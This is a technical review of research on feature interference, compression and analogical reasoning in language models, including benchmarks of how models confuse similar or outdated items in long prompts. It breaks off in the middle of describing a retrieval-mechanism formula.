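The network detects the word well when the surrounding words are ones it usually appeared with in training. But the network's output for the word is higher on a familiar passage that lacks the word than on an unfamiliar passage that contains it. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will match the right answer less closely when the correlations in new text differ from those in training. Their network only reconstructs its input, so the size of this effect in a language model remains unknown.

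### Accidental overlap and real relations

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share dimensions. Interference is incidental when a model packs unrelated topics together to save space, as it might with marine biology and abstract algebra, which rarely appear in the same text. It is structural when the shared space represents a real relation, such as Monday's place between Sunday and Tuesday. A model would be more accurate without incidental interference, but it could lose information it needs if structural interference were removed too.

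They use the matrix F = WWᵀ to find groups of features that interfere. Suppose heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third dimension, at right angles to the triangle for rock, paper and scissors. Multiplying by F stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 1.5 and every vector along the coin's axis by 2. The plane and the axis are eigenspaces of F, and features in different eigenspaces can't interfere. Renumbering the features reorders the table of their dot products but doesn't change F.

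Ivanov and colleagues proved that if a toy network uses its full capacity, each feature lies in a single eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, the networks came close to full capacity. The researchers have not shown that the same holds in language models.

But finding a group does not show why it formed. The 2022 toy model arranges any three equally rare and equally important features in a triangle, even if they are unrelated. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. In their text, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the vectors for the months form a circle.

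Some useful geometry does not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence couldn't have produced a map, but the network's vectors contained one. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent. It was 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the dimensions of the vectors that encode the map, and 22 per cent when they removed those dimensions. Unlike the word grids in the previous section, this map clearly accounts for much of the network's accuracy, though the network is far simpler.

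### Which features occur together

Two features with similar directions do no harm to each other if they are never active at once. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore multiply three quantities:

effective interference = overlap × frequency × strength

Overlap is the dot product of the two features' directions, frequency is how often both features are active together, and strength is the average product of their activations when both are active. Suppose two pairs of features each have a strength of 1. A pair with an overlap of 0.9 that is active together once in 10,000 inputs scores 0.00009. A pair with an overlap of 0.1 that is active together once in ten inputs scores 0.01, more than a hundred times as much.

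They measured this in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features. The autoencoders used vectors from the language model Pythia-160M and had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. During training, total geometric overlap rose while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training had mainly separated the features that were active together. This happened in designs that use the same weights to detect and rebuild a feature. Designs with separate weights kept more positive interference.

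Costa and Tolooshams warn that positive interference, where two features reinforce each other in the reconstructed vector, isn't necessarily beneficial. The features also come from the autoencoder and may differ from the ones Pythia itself uses.

An average over training text can understate interference in a particular prompt. Marian Holt and Marion Holt almost never appear together in training text, so their effective interference is close to zero even if their vectors nearly coincide. But in a prompt about both, the angle between those vectors may matter a great deal.

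In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the angles between concepts' directions help predict errors when a task combines those concepts. In theory, an ideal decoder can recover overlapping features exactly if only a few are active, but noise makes recovery less reliable when their directions are similar. Lu and colleagues therefore measured overlap only among concepts that a task requires together. Small models trained on commands such as "jump left twice" made more errors when overlap was higher. The same pattern appeared in language models that had to combine two facts or recall a fact in another language. This agrees with Costa and Tolooshams, because the task ensures that the concepts occur together.

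In-context learning adds a further complication because these measures consider features active in the same vector, whereas an attention head compares vectors at different positions. A token is never both "Marian" and "Marion", so a model may have little reason to separate them within one position, but a head that searches the prompt for "Marion" still has to tell them apart.

### Prompts that break familiar patterns

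If overlap follows the regularities of training text, a prompt that breaks them should cause errors. Results from Prieto and colleagues support this in one respect, since their network barely recognized "Beatles" without the words that usually appear with it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested small language models on prompts whose examples had inverted labels, with positive reviews marked negative and negative reviews marked positive. The models followed the inverted labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 per cent on another. They had stopped relying consistently on the labels' usual meaning but had not learned the new one.

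The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the inverted one. That result is uninformative, because the true and inverted labels always differ when the prompt swaps a task's only two labels. The experiment also doesn't show that overlapping vectors caused the failures. A model could represent "positive" and "negative" distinctly and still have trouble overriding a strongly learned association.

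### Pretraining as lossy compression

Conklin and colleagues study how training changes a model's representations as a whole. They apply the information bottleneck, introduced at the start of this report, with the preceding text as X, the following text as Y and the model's vectors as Z. They call I(X; Z) complexity and I(Y; Z) expressivity. They measure optimality as expressivity divided by complexity, which approaches 1 when everything the vectors keep about the preceding text helps predict the following text.

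To estimate these quantities, they use the soft assignment to random reference directions described in the first section. A softmax over each vector's cosines with those directions gives shares that add up to 1. They average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result, which is higher when the vectors are more spread out. They also compute the entropy this way for each group of tokens with the same label, such as every occurrence of "doctor", and subtract the average entropy of the groups from the overall entropy.

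The difference estimates how much information the vectors carry about the label. Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common words, "doctor" and "physician". Every "doctor" vector has 90 per cent of its share on one direction, and every "physician" vector has 90 per cent on the other. The overall entropy is 1 bit and the entropy for each word is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. But the vectors distinguish the two words perfectly, so they actually carry 1 bit.

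Conklin and colleagues found two phases in the training of OLMo2 7B, using versions of the model saved at different points. In the first phase, the vectors gained information about the following text. In the second, as improvement in next-token prediction slowed, they lost information about the preceding text, and optimality rose. Expressivity stayed about the same during the second phase when the labels were single tokens, but it fell when they were three or four tokens long, so the vectors also lost some information about the following text.

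The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

They also compared 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations.

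| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The strongest correlation, 0.76, is for preference information, which measures how much the vectors reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a reply. Post-training, the later training that makes models follow instructions, can increase preference information while barely changing complexity. Better post-training might therefore raise both preference information and benchmark scores, without either causing the other. The correlation for how well a model compresses is 0.52, and it doesn't show the direction of cause either. Optimality didn't predict how well models followed instructions.

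The link between compression and generalization was already disputed. As Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that the compression phase can depend on which nonlinear function a network uses. In the same year, Goldfeld and colleagues argued that networks don't necessarily need to compress to generalize. Both objections concern simpler networks, but comparing finished language models can't settle them. That would require an experiment that changes how much a model compresses while keeping its size, data and training objective the same.

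The estimates also cover only short stretches of text. Samples had at most 512 tokens, and labels at most four, because longer sequences recur too rarely to measure. Much of the measured information concerned this local context. The method can't show whether a model keeps two people distinct when their descriptions are hundreds of tokens apart.

Other evidence suggests that models keep far more of a prompt than the question requires. *What do your logits know?* tested three models that read images as well as text. The researchers showed them scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes could read nearly everything from the residual stream, including the sphere's material and the colours of objects the question didn't mention. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained much less of this information.

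The paper gives two reasons why a general-purpose model might not compress strictly. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve earlier information. The information a model will need is also unpredictable, since the next question could be about the material. A model can therefore compress language during training and still retain a particular prompt in detail.

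### Information in weights and in context

A fact in the prompt is often easier to use than the same fact in the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities. Some descriptions appeared only after the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training on these sentences, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt instead, it was nearly always right.

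The advantage was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words. It almost vanished when the dataset's only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. Training also produced some correct reversals when the facts were part of a larger network of knowledge.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) studied the difference in models trained from scratch. The title refers to experiments in which rats learned where food and water were in a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to whichever they needed.

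In one test, the models learned many codebooks, each replacing 40 input symbols with symbols from a larger set. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an example of encoding. The models could recite these pairs, and could use them to encode new messages when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, they almost always failed. The information was in the weights, but the models could rarely use it for a task other than the one they had learned it from.

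Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, largely solved the problem. The researchers always included a relevant document, which a real search system can't guarantee. The models also had to learn how to use such documents. When the training data contained no examples of using one part of a text to answer another, accuracy on the held-out pairs was only about 6 per cent, even with the right document in the prompt.

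Associations in the training data sometimes helped the models answer without retrieval. A model that has never read that eagles have wings may still infer it because eagles resemble other birds. The models did fairly well when such clues were strong, but worse when the researchers weakened them. This fits the account of helpful overlap, since similarity supplies a missing fact when the data follow a pattern, although the researchers didn't examine the models' internal vectors.

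In the Gemini experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that items in the prompt also interfered with one another as the prompt grew longer, so they included only an eighth of the documents for their largest datasets.

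## 2026: How transformers draw analogies, and when the analogies mislead

Lampinen and colleagues give the example of inferring that eagles have wings because other birds do. This is a simple analogy, which carries a property from one entity to a similar one. A model can also draw such an analogy between entities in a prompt. For example, a prompt might describe two invented birds, the tollin and the sarrow, which both have hooked beaks and hunt at night, and add that the tollin nests in caves. If asked where the sarrow nests, a model may well answer "in caves".

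Other analogies carry a relation from one set of entities to another. For example, a prompt might include the facts that Ada manages Ben and mentors Cleo, while Uma manages Vic and mentors Wes. If Ada corresponds to Uma, then Cleo corresponds to Wes. Cleo and Wes may have nothing in common except their places in the two groups.

Blurred representations could explain property analogies directly, since a model that hardly distinguishes the two birds will treat them alike. They explain relation analogies less easily, because the model first has to work out that Cleo and Wes belong together. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) examine how transformers learn each kind.

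### Carrying a property to a similar entity

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, define an analogical argument by two premises and a conclusion:

- Similarity premise: two entities share some known properties.
- Attribution premise: one of them has a further property.
- Conclusion: the other has that property too.

For example, chairs and sofas are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture too.

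The paper proves when a very small network will draw such conclusions. An attention layer mixes the vectors for an entity and a relation, and a linear layer then scores the possible answers. The initial vectors are all at right angles to each other, so "chair" starts out no closer to "sofa" than to any other word.

Training makes the vectors for "sofa" and "chair" similar. Both words have to lead to the answer "resting", so early updates to the attention layer push their vectors in the same direction. In wide networks, the cosine between them approaches 1. When the linear layer then learns to output "furniture" for "sofa", it also does so for "chair", because it receives almost the same input for both words.

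Whether the network draws the conclusion depends on the order of training. It succeeds if it learns all the facts together or learns the shared property first. But if it first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are for resting, accuracy on the conclusion stays at chance. The two words have no answer in common in the first stage, so training doesn't align their vectors. The proof assumes the attention layer is frozen after that stage, which rules out any later alignment, but the same failure occurred in experiments that kept training every layer.

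The proofs also assume small initial weights and a small learning rate. For joint training, they also assume that the network sees facts about shared properties more often than the other facts, although equal frequencies were enough in the experiments.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on sentences like those about chairs and sofas. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model drew the conclusion. The first row is for a GPT-2 model they trained on artificial tokens.

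| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial tokens | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-1B | 73 | 86 | 53 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84 | 75 | 34 |

Learning the shared property last gave the worst results in every model and the least similar vectors. Otherwise, similarity and success were only weakly related. Llama drew more conclusions when it learned the shared property first than when it learned everything together, although its vectors were slightly less similar (0.80 compared with 0.82). In Qwen-3-8B, similarities between whole vectors varied less across the three conditions, so the researchers kept only the strongest 20 per cent of feed-forward activations. The language models' pretraining text probably included the fact that chairs are furniture, so a correct answer didn't always require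 an analogy.

The same mechanism can link two facts in a chain. Given that Lyon is in France and that France uses the euro, a model can infer that Lyon uses the euro if its vectors for Lyon and France are similar. In the small network, this inference worked only if training also included facts that map France to itself, because the network doesn't automatically connect France as an answer with France as an input. GPT-2 drew 99.7 per cent of such conclusions when trained with these extra facts and none when trained without them.

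### Carrying a relation to another set

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied relational analogies using artificial facts. They divided 20 entities into two sets of ten and gave every ordered pair in the first set a relation, drawn at random from up to 10,000. The corresponding pairs in the second set had the same relations. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a functor.

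A small transformer learned three types of facts: single relations, chains of two relations, and correspondences between sets of entities, marked by a special symbol. The researchers left a tenth of the correspondences out of training and tested whether the model could infer them from the relations. It succeeded in the default setting, where a tenth is only one pair out of ten, and in versions with 100 entities.

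The model first memorized its training facts, then learned to combine two relations it had not seen together, and only later inferred the missing correspondences. This last ability depended heavily on the training conditions:

- **Data:** It did not appear with only 100 relations, probably because too few relations leave entities with similar roles. With 1,000, it sometimes appeared and then faded. It also failed when 90 per cent of the correspondences were missing, or when the researchers removed too many of the relations within each set.
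- **Optimization:** Moderate weight decay made it appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevented it. Larger batches generally helped.
- **Scale:** Models with 128 or 256 dimensions learned it more reliably than models with 64 or 512. Deeper models did worse at the default learning rate but did well at a better one.

Most of these choices had much less effect on the ability to combine two relations. If large language models learn relation analogies in the same way, increasing their size may not be enough to guarantee that ability to draw analogies.

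To see how the model made the inference, Minegishi and colleagues tracked the distance between corresponding entities with the Dirichlet energy, the same measure that Park and colleagues used for word grids. The energy fell before accuracy rose. Over the same period, the mapping symbol attended more to the entity before it, and its own vector came to point from that entity towards the counterpart. The model therefore seemed to find the answer by addition:

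counterpart ≈ entity + mapping vector

How close entities are to their counterparts doesn't determine whether adding a single vector maps each one to its counterpart, though. Suppose three entities are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their counterparts are at (3, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 1). Adding (3, 0) to each entity gives its counterpart, yet each pair is 3 apart and contributes 9 to the energy. If the counterparts were at (−1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 2), each pair would contribute only 1, but no single vector would map all three. The direction of the mapping vector is thus better evidence for addition than the fall in energy. The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence about the mechanism is correlational.

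The researchers also looked for this pattern in Gemma 2 models, using a prompt much like the one about Ada and Uma but with numbered symbols. Gemma 2 2B gave the right answer a probability of 74 per cent. In later layers, the vectors for corresponding symbols moved closer together as the right answer became more likely. Llama models and a test with natural-language analogies showed similar trends. But corresponding symbols in this prompt come before the same letters or punctuation marks, and late layers largely represent the next token, so the vectors could become similar for that reason alone.

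In two other versions of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong answer, 6, to the correct answer, 7. It did so by 41 to 27 per cent when the relation symbols were different, and by 46 to 9 per cent when the brackets around the symbols were removed. In both prompts, 6 had followed the previous mapping symbol, so an ordinary induction circuit would make the same mistake even if the model didn't confuse similar entities.

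### When resemblance gives a false answer

Property analogies fail when two entities share most of their properties but not the one in question. Bats and swallows both fly and catch insects, but only swallows lay eggs. Suppose training gives the two words unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the model scores "lays eggs" along the direction of the swallow vector and swallows score 4, bats score 3.8, so the model predicts that bats lay eggs almost as confidently as it does for swallows.

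The vectors still differ, so another readout could separate them. But the difference between them has a length of only 0.32, so a readout vector that gives swallows 4 and bats −4 must have a length of about 25, compared with 5.7 if the vectors were at right angles. Weight decay discourages such large weights. The separation is also fragile, since an error of length 0.16 in the bat vector can reverse the answer.

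Some false conclusions of this kind are reasonable guesses rather than confusions. A model with no information about how bats reproduce might reasonably guess from what it knows about swallows, just as the bird avoids a second berry after the first makes it ill. But if the claim about blurring is right, a model may give the wrong answer even when it has the right information about bats.

Neither ICML paper measures such errors. Xu and colleagues count how often a model carries the property over, whether or not the conclusion is true, so concluding that bats lay eggs would count as a success. In their data, no fact about a target entity conflicts with the analogy. Minegishi and colleagues count wrong answers, and found that accuracy fell when they randomly changed some relations in one set. But they didn't test whether the wrong answers tended to be entities similar to the right one. The claim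 that aligned vectors cause false analogies as well as good ones is therefore an inference from the mechanism.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, come closer to measuring both generalization and error. They fine-tuned five language models on facts about invented people. In one set, everyone in a given city spoke the language actually used there. Other sets paired facts arbitrarily, such as having everyone from France program in Java. The training data included both facts for a fifth of the people and only the first fact for the rest. The researchers then ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank.

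The expected answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 for real languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairings. A model guessing at random among the five answers of the right type would average 2. The models therefore learned some arbitrary pairings well, others barely and a few not at all. Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary answers hallucinations, although a consistent pattern in the training data partly supported them.

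In a one-layer model, both the useful and the unsupported answers were traced to gradient descent's preference for a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm. Such a matrix tends to use few independent directions. This is a form of compression in the weights, and it ties two facts together whether or not one explains the other.

### What training stored and what the prompt adds

Models may be able to complete many analogies while learning very little from the prompt. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (2024), Wibisono and Wang studied prompts that list six countries with their capitals and end with a seventh country. They proved that even a pre-transformer model that averages word vectors and ignores word order can complete such prompts in most of the cases they studied. If "Peru" and "Lima" often occur together in the training text, "Peru" makes "Lima" more likely. The other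 capitals in the prompt help the model choose a capital instead of, for example, a currency.

LLaMA 2 gave the right capital 96 per cent of the time when the capital was the country's largest city, but 58 per cent of the time when it wasn't. This fits the explanation, since large cities appear in more text, but Wibisono and Wang stress that their proof doesn't show that transformers work this way. Co-occurrence also isn't enough for every task. For example, a model needs to use word order to give the first letter of each word.

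In older word-vector models, king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that this pattern survives even when the word pairs that illustrate the relation never occur together in the training text. Its explanation is that words share underlying attributes, such as male or royal, which affect how often they occur with many other words.

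The table separates what each model learned in training from what it had to take from its prompt.

| Experiment | Stored in training | Supplied by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Facts about both entities | An entity and the relation to complete |
| Huang and colleagues | Facts about people and the pairing between facts | A person and the relation to complete |
| Minegishi and colleagues, small models | Relations and most correspondences | An entity and the mapping symbol |
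| Wibisono and Wang | Which words occur together | Examples that select the relation |
| Minegishi and colleagues, Gemma 2 | General abilities | All the relations and one correspondence |

Only the Gemma 2 experiment requires a model to learn new relations in context. In the capital-city prompts, the examples show which relation to apply, but the model already learned that relation in training. The other three experiments only test recall of stored knowledge.

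The prompt that pairs "physician" with 7 falls between these cases, because the model learns the similarity between "doctor" and "physician" in training but gets the number from the prompt. Xu and colleagues explain how the similarity could arise, but they don't test whether a model extends a fact about one word to a similar word when the fact appears only in the prompt.

### Altered and misleading analogies

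Language models are good at ordinary analogies between words. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people often rated the models' answers above other people's. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to …", models answered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. Such tests can't distinguish reasoning about relations from familiarity with the words.

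*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet. People could generally still solve these, but the models did worse than with the ordinary alphabet.

Long, Xu and Parhi repeated this kind of test in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026). The model has to infer a rule from an example and apply it to new letters. For example, if the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z and the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, "m q a" becomes "m q t". The table shows percentage accuracy on 600 problems per column, first with adjacent letters and then with letters two places apart.

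| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5 per cent on the harder version. GPT-5.4's results show that a model can follow an order that conflicts with a very familiar one. The weaker models had particular trouble repairing a sequence that contained a wrong letter. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 3 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3 7 per cent. Long and colleagues don't report whether the wrong answers followed the ordinary alphabet. If the answers did, it would show that familiar associations were interfering.

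Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested whether analogies in the same prompt interfere with each other. Each analogy linked two words, each with a short code, and a rule changed the first code into the second. For instance, Nevada had the code "ho" and Las Vegas had "!ho", so the rule was to add an exclamation mark. Other rules added a hash sign or brackets. The prompt also contained four distracting sets of examples that followed different rules.

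Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters averaged 52.3 per cent accuracy when the distractors came from another subject, such as animals, but only 21.0 per cent when they came from the same subject as the question. Choosing one of the three rules at random would give about 33 per cent, so the same-subject distractors seem to have misled the models.

The claim about blurring predicts this, but the prompt may also have been ambiguous. The published template doesn't mark which examples belong with the question, so if they all concern geography, even a careful reader may not know which rule to use. In another task, the question named an item from the right chain of events, and accuracy was no lower with similar distractors (97.8 per cent) than with dissimilar ones (93.8 per cent). Similar material therefore seems to interfere mainly when nothing else in the prompt identifies the right item.

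An analogy can mislead a model even without competing examples. *Metaphor-Induced Algorithmic Steering* (2026) reports that metaphors in a coding model's instructions can steer it towards a less efficient algorithm by carrying over a procedure from the scene they describe.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the bats and swallows in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They paired up scientists who had very similar profiles, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. In a simplified example, the model must decide whether a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity refers to Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Four families of models answered 2,925 such questions at two levels of reasoning effort.

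Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent when the prompt gave only the two scientists' names. They fell to between 0 and 3.4 per cent when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, with no errors in six of the eight settings. These models could therefore compare two similar people almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the facts.

Many of the errors also occurred when the model could recall the relevant facts but didn't use them in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, was wrong on 23.9 per cent of the questions. In 61 per cent of those cases, it correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for each scientist.

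Fame doesn't explain the errors, because models made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Similarity between the scientists might explain them, but Hu and colleagues tested only similar pairs, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from similarity.

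## 2025 to 2026: Which confusions can be predicted, detected and repaired

Claude Sonnet 4.6 confused similar people in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Anyone who relies on a model that makes such errors would want to know how often it will confuse items in a given kind of prompt, which item it will name instead of the right one, and whether a particular answer is wrong. These questions need different evidence. For example, a test might show that a model names the wrong animal for one person in ten without showing whose animal it names instead or which answers to distrust.

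### How often models confuse items

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) measured how often models return an outdated value. The prompts list values for up to 46 categories, and each new value for a category replaces the previous one. A short prompt might set "visual art" to Braque, then "tools" to plunger, then "visual art" to Pollock. At the end, the model has to report every category's current value. Psychologists use similar tests to study proactive interference, in which older memories disturb newer ones.

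Each category received between 3 and 400 values, shuffled among those of the other categories. Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. It fell more slowly in larger models. Medium-sized and large models all started with perfect scores, but at 400 values all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. When the updates came in a fixed order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

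The attention formula gives a curve of roughly the first shape. The words "visual art" are the same every time, so every earlier value matches the category as well as the latest one does, and only information about order can separate them. Suppose an attention head scores the latest value 3 points higher than each earlier one. The latest value then gets 91 per cent of the attention when there are 3 values, 69 per cent with 10, 41 per cent with 30, 17 per cent with 100 and 5 per cent with 400. As in the n-item formula of Nurisso and colleagues, identification gets harder as the number of competing items grows. Wang and Sun did not look inside the models, so this is only a possible explanation.

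More updates also make a prompt longer, and length alone might cause errors. To rule this out, Wang and Sun kept the list at 46 categories with 125 or 350 values each, and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it reported two categories, but less than 5 per cent of the time when it reported all 46. They conclude that interference limits models independently of prompt length.

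However, each category has the same number of outdated values whether the model reports two categories or 46. The drop therefore reflects the difficulty of answering many questions at once, and is little evidence about confusion between similar items. A better control would replace most of a category's old values with unrelated text of the same length.

Another of their experiments has a similar problem. They joined several words into a single value, and accuracy fell below 40 per cent in every model at ten words and close to zero in most models at forty. But if only perfect copies counted, a model that copied each word correctly 90 per cent of the time would get 35 per cent of ten-word values and about 1 per cent of forty-word values right, even without interference between values.

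The main result, that accuracy falls as outdated values accumulate, has held up in a later comparison of 39 models. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used similar lists with 3 to 300 values per category and asked for either the first value or the latest. With 3 values, average accuracy was 94 per cent on both questions. With 300, it was 25 per cent on the first value and 3 per cent on the latest. All 39 models did better overall on the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually forget the older item more easily.

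Neither study found that a longer context window helped. Model size predicted accuracy on the latest value in Wang and Sun's study, but only accuracy on the first value in Chattaraj and Raj's. The latter finding is weak because many of the models tested are commercial ones whose sizes are secret, and Chattaraj and Raj estimate the same 2.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and the small GPT-5-nano.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's results into one score per question, with a maximum of about 188. On the question about the latest value, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, so this kind of interference is not a fixed property of transformers. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0, which is exactly the score a model would get if it were always right with 3 values and always wrong with 10 or more. If that happened, the cause may have been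 a misread question or a limit on answer length, because gradual confusion would not produce such a sudden collapse.

Even a reliable average can poorly predict accuracy on a single prompt. With 200 or more values, accuracy on the latest values in any one session tended to be either above 85 per cent or below 5 per cent.

### Near-identical items in long prompts

Newer models have improved greatly on a related test, OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes the task as finding a specific instance of a repeated request in a long artificial conversation. For example, the conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the third poem.

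In September 2025, *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) included MRCR in a Stanford leaderboard of five long-context tasks, many of which were still hard for recent models. But GPT-5 scored 95.2 per cent on an easy version of MRCR, with two matching requests and up to 128,000 tokens. The version with eight matching requests and up to a million tokens was much harder. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on prompts of between 512,000 and a million tokens.

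Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model, gave these percentages for the version with eight requests:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

On the longest prompts, OpenAI's models went from 63 points below a perfect score to 4 points below in well under a year. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long prompts. The announcement doesn't include scores on this test for Claude or Gemini models.

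The improvement may come partly from better reasoning. OpenAI reports the best result across all levels of reasoning effort, and a model that can write notes before it answers could list all eight poems and count them. It could then answer correctly even if its attention heads still blur the poems together.

MRCR also has only eight competing items, compared with hundreds in the longest update lists. The requests are identical, so the model has to tell them apart by order. A high score shows that a model can count occurrences across a very long prompt, but not that it can distinguish Marian Holt from Marion Holt.

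### Which item a model names instead

The update lists give some evidence about which wrong value a model will return. Wang and Sun found that when a category had few values, the wrong answers were mostly values just before the latest one. As values accumulated, the errors spread to much earlier ones. With the longest lists, models often returned one of the first few values or a word that had never appeared in the prompt.

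Chattaraj and Raj found a different pattern. When they asked for the latest of three values, most wrong answers came from the start of the list. With longer lists, the average position of the wrong answers moved towards the middle, where it would be if models picked an outdated value at random. Only 0.2 per cent of the errors on this question were invented words. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and word lists, but the disagreement means that neither pattern can safely be used to predict a particular wrong answer.

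Chattaraj and Raj also found that fewer than 1 per cent of errors were values from another category. Similarity between categories could explain this, since "visual art" matches itself perfectly and hardly matches "tools" at all, but it can't explain which of the outdated artists a model outputs, because they all follow the same two words.

*Mixing Mechanisms*, by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, offers a more precise prediction for lists in which each item appears once. The researchers identified three ways in which a model finds an answer. For the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", they work like this:

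- The positional mechanism notes that pie is in the second clause, then retrieves the name in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains pie, then retrieves the name linked to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to Ann, which an earlier step has already found by way of pie, and retrieves the name that the pointer matches.

The reflexive mechanism exists because attention can only read from the current and earlier tokens. Ann comes before pie, so the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, and a search for pie can't find it directly. The model can instead first collect a pointer to Ann from the vector at "pie", which can contain information about her. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the answer comes after the name, so the lexical mechanism can find it directly.

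All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers took the vector at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into another. The prompt that received the vector was:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

The vector came from a prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and which asked what Ann loves. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

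| Mechanism | What the inserted vector would carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to pie | pie |
| None | Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The reflexive result could also occur if the inserted vector already contained the finished answer, "pie". To test this, the researchers changed the source prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the receiving prompt didn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they inserted the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they inserted it one layer later. The vector at the usual layer therefore carried a pointer that had nothing to match in the receiving prompt, and the finished answer appeared only at the next layer.

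The researchers then used lists of 20 clauses, each linking three items. When the inserted vector pointed to a clause at the beginning or end of the list, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position. When it pointed to the middle, the positional mechanism explained only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many other answers matched none of the three mechanisms exactly but clustered in clauses near the one the positional mechanism indicated.

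In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. It relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its clause, and on the reflexive one when the answer was the first. Nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same general mixture.

They combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each clause i a score:

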